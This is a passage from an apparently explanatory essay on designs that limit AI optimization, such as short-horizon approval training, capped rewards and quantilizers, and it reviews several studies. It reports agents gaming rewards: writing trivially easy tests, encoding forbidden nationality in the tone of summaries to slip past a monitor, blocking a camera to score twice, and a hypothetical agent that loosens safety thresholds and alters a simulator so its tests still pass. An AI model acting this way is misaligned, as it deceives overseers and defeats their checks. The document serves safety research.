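Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings where exploiting the reward takes more than one step. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model was already good at programming, so the researchers prompted it to write incorrect solutions at first, to leave room for improvement through training. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but overly simple tests, which were easy to pass. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The short-horizon agent earned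 less reward but wrote better code.

In the second setting, the same kind of model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, this agent's accuracy dropped sharply. The short-horizon agent's accuracy hardly changed, and was about as high as possible without knowing the nationality.

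The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. This cheating became more common as the researchers lengthened the horizon. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the released data that, in a version with a neural network, the ordinarily trained agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and the short-horizon agent in none.

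To verify this design, a checker would read the training code to make sure that later rewards never flow back to earlier actions. It is just as important that approval come from the overseer's judgment of the plan, not from the plan's results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model finished the job. The agent quickly learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy would pick up the nationality, and the cheating came back.

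Such judgments are hard to automate. Heath replaced the exact approval signal with classifiers trained to predict intended behavior and cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, versus 99.9% with exact approval. Heath's run had 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments had about a million, so the agent may have been undertrained. An agent that rarely finishes the task also has little opportunity to cheat at it, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

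Even a perfect check of the training code would not rule out tricks that take a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers to the tests, because the method doesn't prevent them. The method also leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues add that it only removes a reason for training to teach multi-step tricks, and that a model could still pursue them because of a character it acquired some other way.

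Short-horizon training also doesn't make an agent a weak optimizer by any measure in bits. A single purchase has no later steps, so an agent trained this way to save money would learn to pick the supplier that saves 7, just as the maximizer does. The method limits how far ahead training rewards the agent for planning, but not how hard the agent optimizes within that horizon.

### Capped rewards

Limiting how much reward an agent can ever collect seems like a direct way to remove the incentive for extreme behavior. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with a reward modeled on hunger. The agent has three needs that grow over time: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each starts at 0.5. The total drive $D$ is the sum of their squares, and the reward at each step is the amount by which $D$ falls. Over an episode of $T$ steps, all the intermediate values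 cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-D_T\;\le\;D_0=3\times 0.5^2=0.75.$$

An agent could collect at most 0.75 this way. Solving the task earned a separate reward of up to 1. In the main environment, the task was to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 training runs solved the task with this action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second environment, 0 of 20 runs solved the task with the action and 20 of 20 solved it without. The agents collected nearly all the satisfaction the cap allowed and left the task undone.

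They did so even though the strategy scored poorly on their own reward. When replayed, the trained agents earned average total rewards of around 0.7, after a small discount for delay. On every layout checked, an agent that reset its needs once or twice and then solved the task could have earned at least 1.46. The reward therefore favored solving the task, but the agents' choices stayed close to random, and in some settings they used the reset less often than random choice would. For this reason, Metoyer prefers to say that the agents failed to learn the task, not that they learned to tamper. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset fixed the problem in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 fixed it in only 3.

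A checker could have proved the cap before training began, and the cap held throughout, but the proof would not have helped predict what the agents would do. Capping reward also doesn't limit how strongly an agent optimizes. Suppose a purchasing agent gets no extra reward for savings above 4 units, so four suppliers tie for best. Training may lead the agent to choose any of them, including the one that saves 7 units. An agent that always picks that supplier still scores 3 bits for saving money.

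### The cost of holding back

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) considers these designs and is skeptical of limiting the amount of optimization. It argues that satisficers, which take the first action above some threshold, and quantilizers both restrict planning and execution everywhere, including where strong optimization would be harmless. It therefore doesn't expect them to be worth the lost performance. It is more favorable to short-horizon training with approval, the only one of these designs that it describes as tested in frontier systems.

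That method can also keep an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained for approval would probably never learn to play it. They advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025 because those systems posed limited risks. That reasoning looks weaker after July 2026, when a model attacked real people during a security evaluation.

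Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. A trained model never fully satisfies its training objective, they say, because its data, size and training time are finite. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developer wants, so Goodhart's law applies, and nobody can predict the point at which strong optimization will lead to serious failures. But if nobody can predict that point, it is also hard to say where the limit should be.

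Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that a limit can be beneficial as well as necessary. They imagine a coding agent that manages a power grid and whose goal is to reduce recorded outages. An incompetent agent would struggle to get a single change accepted. A very competent one might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent avoids catastrophe only if its goal contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

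Their limited agent maximizes an imperfect reward minus a KL penalty for departing from $P_0$, a random choice among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the goal. The optimization pressure, $\lambda$, sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. They prove that even if the reward is limited to a tiny amount of information about the true goal, some reward and some $\lambda$ above zero give a better result than $P_0$, provided that the policies in $P_0$ aren't all equally good. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The result is modest because it shows only that a suitable reward and pressure exist. The gain may be very small, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right $\lambda$.

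Google DeepMind's judgment is compatible with these theorems because a limited agent can lose measured performance and still do better at what people want. In the programming experiment, for example, the short-horizon agent earned less reward but wrote better code. Developers who compare designs by the reward being optimized will overstate how much worse a limit makes an agent.

How much performance a quantilizer gives up depends on how rare good outcomes are under its base. With a million suppliers whose savings are evenly spaced, picking at random from the top 1% loses almost none of the possible savings. But if the task is to find a drug and only one candidate in a billion works, a quantilizer with $q=1\%$ and random candidates as its base would find it once in ten million tries. Google DeepMind's objection is strongest for discoveries of this kind, which are much of the reason for building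 advanced AI.

If the base already proposed good drugs, the quantilizer would need less selection to find one that works. But such a base would probably be a highly trained model, and the guarantee would hold only relative to that model. The checker would then have to show that the base is safe, which for a trained model means going back to tests of its behavior.
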